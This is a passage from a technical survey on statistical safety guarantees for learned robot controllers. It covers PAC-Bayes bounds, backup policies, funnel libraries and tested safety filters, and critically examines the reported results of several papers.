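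The bound treats the filter as part of the policy. Suppose engineers add a braking filter to a delivery robot but overestimate its brakes. The filter acts too late in some environments, and the robot crashes. Those crashes raise the average cost in the sample, so the bound on the failure rate rises too and remains valid. A worst-case proof based on the same mistake would not apply to the robot. But the bound is only statistical, so even with a perfect filter and no failures in the sample, it would still allow a small failure rate in new environments.

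### A backup policy that learns from near misses

Hsu and colleagues used this design for a four-legged robot that crosses furnished rooms with a colour camera and no map. Either of two neural networks can control the robot. The task policy steers it towards a target, and the backup policy is meant only to keep it away from furniture and walls.

The backup policy learns by trial and error, with a rule adapted from the one for the reachability value function. Let ℓ(s) be the robot's distance to the nearest obstacle. A network Q estimates the smallest distance that will occur if the robot carries out command a after seeing image o, and then does its best to stay safe:

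Q(o, a) = (1 − γ)ℓ(s) + γ max_a′ min( ℓ(s), Q(o′, a′) )

Here o′ and a′ are the next image and command. In the furnished rooms, the discount factor γ rises from 0.8 to 0.99 during training. Suppose the robot is moving at 1 metre per second towards a wall 1 metre ahead and can no longer avoid it. At ten commands per second, it will hit the wall in ten steps. The true smallest distance is zero, but the rule gives 0.64 metres for γ = 0.8 and 0.05 metres for γ = 0.99.

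Unlike the full reachability game, this rule has no opponent choosing disturbances. It identifies the worst moment of a rollout but not the worst slip or push that could occur during it.

Before each step, the robot checks Q for the task policy's command and carries out the command if the value is at least 0.10, or roughly 10 centimetres of clearance. Otherwise the backup policy takes over, which can turn the robot and slow it to 0.2 metres per second but cannot stop it. In realistic rooms, the robot reached its target 67.8% of the time with a threshold of 0.05, 78.6% with 0.10 and 76.2% with 0.15. A low threshold lets the robot pass too close to furniture, while a high one can send it away from the target or into a tight corner.

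### A PAC-Bayes bound around both policies

The method, Sim-to-Lab-to-Real, has three stages. In the "Sim" stage, both networks learn in 500 simulated rooms with randomly placed furniture. The task policy also receives a list of 30 random numbers, z, and earns extra reward when different values of z lead to recognizably different routes.

In the "Lab" stage, Hsu and colleagues freeze both networks and adjust only the distribution of z, using up to 1,000 new rooms. This distribution is the prior before the stage and the posterior after it. Because z is short, the KL divergence stays manageable, as it did when Ren and colleagues trained an arm to grip mugs. A run succeeds only if the robot reaches the target without a collision. In the "Real" stage, the robot runs in real rooms.

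The table gives success rates with 1,000 Lab environments, guaranteed at 99% confidence and measured in new simulated rooms of the same kind.

| Lab environments | No backup: guaranteed | No backup: measured | With backup: guaranteed | With backup: measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small rooms with simple obstacles | 73.5% | 88.6% | 87.6% | 94.5% |
| The same, with higher minimum speeds | 77.8% | 84.3% | 82.0% | 88.0% |
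| The same, with a required direction of arrival | 46.8% | 59.0% | 75.7% | 85.1% |
| Crowded furnished rooms | 25.4% | 32.7% | 62.3% | 70.3% |
| Realistic furnished rooms | 29.7% | 36.6% | 70.1% | 78.6% |

In the realistic rooms, the backup policy raised the guaranteed success rate by 40.4 percentage points and the measured rate by 42.0. The stronger guarantee therefore came from better driving and not from a tighter bound. (The paper's text describes the bound as improving from 0.366 to 0.786, but its results table shows that these are the measured rates.)

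The comparison overstates the backup policy's benefit because the alternative was weak. Without a backup, the varied routes caused so many collisions that training may have suffered, and in furnished rooms the policy without a backup did worse than a single policy without z. An earlier method, SQRL, also has a safety network but trains it only on whether collisions occurred. It succeeded in 71.2% of new realistic rooms, 7.4 percentage points less than the method with the backup policy.

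SQRL has no PAC-Bayes bound because it trains a single policy, but a held-out test could give a lower bound on its success rate. If SQRL succeeded in 71.2% of 1,000 test rooms, the test would guarantee a success rate of at least 67.7%. The same test would guarantee at least 75.4% for the new method, whereas the PAC-Bayes bound guarantees 70.1%.

### Ten real rooms

The certificate covers new rooms from the same distribution as the Lab rooms, which were all simulated. Their layouts came from 3D-FRONT, a library of professionally designed virtual interiors. Hsu and colleagues assume no distribution shift between Lab and Real. They support this assumption by citing the realistic layouts and a simulator fitted to the real robot's motion and camera position.

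The real test used ten locations in a Princeton University building that seemed about as difficult as the Lab rooms. Each policy ran three times in each location.

| | With backup | No backup | SQRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success in simulation | 78.6% | 36.6% | 71.2% |
| Real runs that reached the target | 23 of 30 | 13 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Real runs without a collision | 26 of 30 | 13 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

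Hsu and colleagues say these results validate the guarantee. The real success rate of 76.7% is consistent with the guaranteed 70.1%, but 23 successes in 30 independent runs would show only that the rate is at least about 54%, at 99% confidence. Three runs in the same room are not independent, and the researchers chose the rooms instead of drawing them at random.

With the backup policy, three runs ended without the robot colliding or succeeding. All three were in the same cluttered room, where the backup policy kept turning the robot away from the middle. When the researchers lowered the threshold to 0.05, the robot reached the target.

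An exact reachability filter would prevent every collision from a safe starting state. With the learned filter, the robot still collided in 20.6% of new realistic rooms in simulation. The bound accounts for these collisions, but the worst-case guarantee no longer holds. The backup policy also reduced collisions during Lab training, by 4% to 77% compared with earlier methods that use a safety network. This reduction is useful if training happens on real hardware, but the bound doesn't cover collisions during training.

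### Funnels for the wind and samples for the obstacles

A robot can keep more of the worst-case guarantee if it learns only which manoeuvre to choose. In *Learning Provably Robust Motion Planners Using Funnel Libraries*, Gurgen, Majumdar and Veer (2021) trained planners for a simulated drone flying among 50 cylinders and a simulated car overtaking slower traffic on a five-lane road. The drone has seven manoeuvres, and the car has three (keep its lane, move one lane left or move one lane right).

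Before training, a reachability program calculates a funnel around each manoeuvre that contains the robot's path under any disturbance within fixed limits. Each funnel ends inside the entrance of all the others, so the robot can carry out the manoeuvres in any order. A neural network scores the manoeuvres, using a depth image for the drone and the positions of the five nearest vehicles for the car, and the robot carries out the one with the highest score.

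During training, the cost depends on the funnels instead of the robot's actual path. If the first funnel to touch an obstacle is the eighth of 14, the robot has completed seven manoeuvres and the cost is 0.5. A robot that stays inside its funnels cannot hit anything they miss, so

c(π, E, w) ≤ C(π, E) for every w in W

where c is the actual cost in environment E with disturbance w, and C is the funnel cost. This inequality is the worst-case part. It requires correct equations of motion and disturbances within W, and it applies to one obstacle field at a time. The PAC-Bayes bound adds a limit on the average of C over new fields from the same distribution. Together they limit the drone's average cost even if every field comes with the most harmful wind in W for that field.

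This division suits engineers who can set a limit on the wind but can only sample obstacle fields.

For each robot, Gurgen and colleagues drew 40 networks from a trained prior and calculated the bound from 4,000 environments, at 99% confidence. The table gives average costs.

| Planner | Guaranteed limit | Measured without disturbances | Measured with random disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, trained with funnels | 16.2% | 13.8% | 14.4% |
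| Car, trained without funnels | 16.7% | 15.8% | 17.4% |
| Drone, trained with funnels | 19.7% | 15.7% | 19.0% |

The bound for the car trained without funnels applies only when there are no disturbances. With disturbances, the measured share of manoeuvres not completed exceeded it. The test used random disturbances, so the most harmful ones could have left more manoeuvres uncompleted. The collision rates may be higher than the shares of manoeuvres not completed.

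The argument also has a gap, because the funnel cost assumes that the drone chooses the same manoeuvres in wind as in still air. Wind moves the drone slightly, which changes its depth image, and the network may then choose a manoeuvre whose funnel hits a cylinder. Gurgen and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the funnels keep the drone close enough to its planned path for the images to stay similar.

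The reported figures suggest that the effect matters. The 19.7% limit implies that the average funnel cost in the 4,000 training fields was at most about 17%. If the inequality held, the cost in wind should have been near or below that figure, but it was 19.0%. The guaranteed limit apparently held because of its statistical margin, not because the funnels covered every flight. To ensure that the funnels cover every flight, engineers would have to check every manoeuvre that the network might choose from anywhere in a funnel, which would require knowing how the images change with position.

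The disturbances were also mild. The limit on the drone's unwanted acceleration was 0.1 m/s², about 1% of gravity.

### Controllers that are stable whatever their weights

A statistical bound can be added without weakening the worst-case claim if that claim holds for every policy that training could produce. In *PAC-Bayesian Optimal Control with Stability and Generalization Guarantees*, Boroujeni, Galimberti and colleagues (2025) start with a robot that is stable, either on its own or with a simple controller. At each step, a program subtracts the state predicted by the equations of motion from the actual state to get the disturbance. A neural network then turns past disturbances into a command. The whole system is stable if the network is stable, and some network designs are stable for any choice of weights.

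The PAC-Bayes posterior can therefore contain only stable controllers. The statistical bound separately limits a controller's average cost under new disturbances from the training distribution. It applies to a single controller drawn from the posterior, not just to the average over draws.

Stability is a weaker property than safety. It means that disturbances with finite total energy produce a response with finite total energy, but a stable drone could still swing into a wall. The proof also requires exact equations of motion. If they are inexact, the program treats errors in its model as disturbances, and the feedback can make the system unstable.

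### Testing a learned safe set

A safe set computed from a learned reachability function comes without a proof that it is safe. *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (2025) aims to restore the worst-case guarantee by verifying the network after training and using any counterexamples to improve it. Lin and Bansal instead use random tests, which need only a simulator.

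In one of their examples, three cars with nine state variables in total must avoid each other. The candidate safe set contains every state where the learned value is above a threshold. A computer draws random states from this set, simulates the learned controller from each one and counts the collisions. This count gives a limit on the share of unsafe states, calculated with the same exact binomial formula as in a held-out test, but with starting states in place of environments.

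In one test, 731 of 3,684,118 sampled states led to a collision, so with 90% confidence, at most 0.021% of the states in the set are unsafe. Reducing the permitted chance of a misleading sample from 10% to one in ten million billion raises the limit only to 0.026%, because the sample is so large. A team could even test a thousand thresholds, divide that smaller chance among them and still get a limit of 0.027%.

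Lin and Bansal's earlier method accepted only regions with no collisions in the sample. Allowing a few collisions increased the certified volume from 0.56 to 0.81, while the guaranteed share of safe states fell from 99.999% to 99.974%. For a rocket that had to land without entering no-go zones, no threshold gave a region that was 99.99% safe. After retraining the network on the outcomes of simulated flights, the researchers certified a region with a volume of 0.19.

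Lin and Bansal's simulations included no disturbances, and they leave worst-case disturbances to future work. Unlike a reachability proof, the test can limit the share of unsafe states but cannot rule them out.

That share depends on how the computer samples the states. A filter lets the policy drive up to the edge of the safe set, where errors in the learned value matter most. If all the unsafe states lay in an outer layer making up 1% of the set, a limit of 0.026% for the whole set would allow 2.6% of the states in that layer to be unsafe. A policy that repeatedly triggers the filter would spend much of its time in that layer.

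### Testing the filter and the policy together

Testing on whole trajectories from realistic starting states avoids this problem, because the trajectories visit the edge of the safe set as often as the robot does in use. In *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025) tested filters this way on a simulated car that overtakes one vehicle while avoiding an oncoming one. Without a filter, the car collided or left the road in 46% of trials.

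The experiment used five pairs of value networks and backup policies that differed only in their random starting weights. Conformal prediction set each filter's margin from the value network's errors at 10,000 states, each taken from a different trajectory. An error was the amount by which the network overestimated the safety that its backup policy achieved. The backup policy takes over when the learned value of the next state is at or below the margin.

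Tabbara and colleagues acknowledge that using the margin affects which states the car visits, so the old and new errors may not be exchangeable. Their final certificate doesn't require them to be. They stop changing the controller, run it on N new trajectories from random starting states and count the failures, k. They express the result as a probability distribution for the safety rate, Beta(N − k, k + 1), which gives the same limit as an ordinary held-out test.

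The five individual filters failed in 2% to 22% of 50 trials. The one that failed most often had the largest margin, which made it the most cautious. Tabbara and colleagues suggest that it switched so early that its backup policy had to drive in situations it had rarely encountered in training. A larger margin can therefore make a learned filter less safe, and the failure rate measured by testing the complete controller includes this effect.

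A combination of the five filters keeps the car on its ordinary controller as long as at least one network's rating of the next state, minus that network's margin, still counts as safe. Otherwise, the car follows the backup policy with the highest rating. This rule is optimistic, because one network that wrongly rates a state safe can delay the switch to a backup policy, but the combination failed in only 4% of trials.

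The best single filter failed once in 50 trials and the combination failed twice, too small a difference to establish which is safer. At 99% confidence, the upper limit on the failure rate is 12.6% for the single filter and 15.8% for the combination. If a team picked the single filter as the best of the five after seeing these results, it would have to account for that selection, and the filter's limit would rise to 15.7%. If the combination failed 40 times in 1,000 trials, the same 4% rate, its limit would be 5.7%.

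A test before deployment doesn't cover later changes in the surroundings. Huriot and colleagues therefore adjust the margin while the robot is running. After each step, their program compares the predicted safety of the last command with a new estimate based on the next image. If the prediction was too optimistic by more than the margin, this counts as an error. The program then updates the permitted error rate αₜ:

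αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ)

Here α is the target rate, λ is the learning rate, and errₜ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Each error lowers αₜ, which tends to widen the margin. Over T steps, the share of errors differs from α by at most

( max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + λ ) / (λT)

With α and α₁ equal to 0.1 and λ equal to 0.05, this is 0.19 after 100 steps and 0.019 after 1,000. The result holds for any sequence of events, so it still applies under a distribution shift. But the new estimate comes from the same learned networks as the prediction. If the networks do not detect a glass door in any image, the two estimates agree and the program records no error before the robot hits the door. The guarantee limits how often predictions are too optimistic compared with the networks' later estimates, but it does not limit how often the robot collides.

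### Adding the chance that a condition fails

A statistical bound can also cover the conditions of a worst-case proof. The funnel guarantee applies only while the wind stays within W, but engineers can estimate how often it leaves W. Since the cost never exceeds 1, and assuming that the funnel inequality holds inside W,

average cost ≤ average funnel cost + Pr(w is outside W)

If the wind stays within the limit in 460 independent records, each as long as a flight, we can be 99% confident that it will exceed the limit on no more than 1% of flights. Adding this 1% to the drone's 19.7% bound gives a combined bound of 20.7%. The confidence drops to 98% because either sample could be misleading.

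Engineers can also use the sum to choose the wind limit W. A higher limit makes violations rarer but widens the funnels and increases the funnel cost. A team can calculate both terms for several limits, divide δ among them and use the limit with the lowest total.

Both terms still rely on the assumption that future flights resemble the sample. Wind records from summer, for example, may not represent winter. *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control* (2026) applies worst-case reasoning to this assumption, using a PAC-Bayes bound that allows for some Wasserstein distance between the training and deployment distributions. To use the bound, the team needs an upper limit on that distance, which the training sample alone cannot provide.
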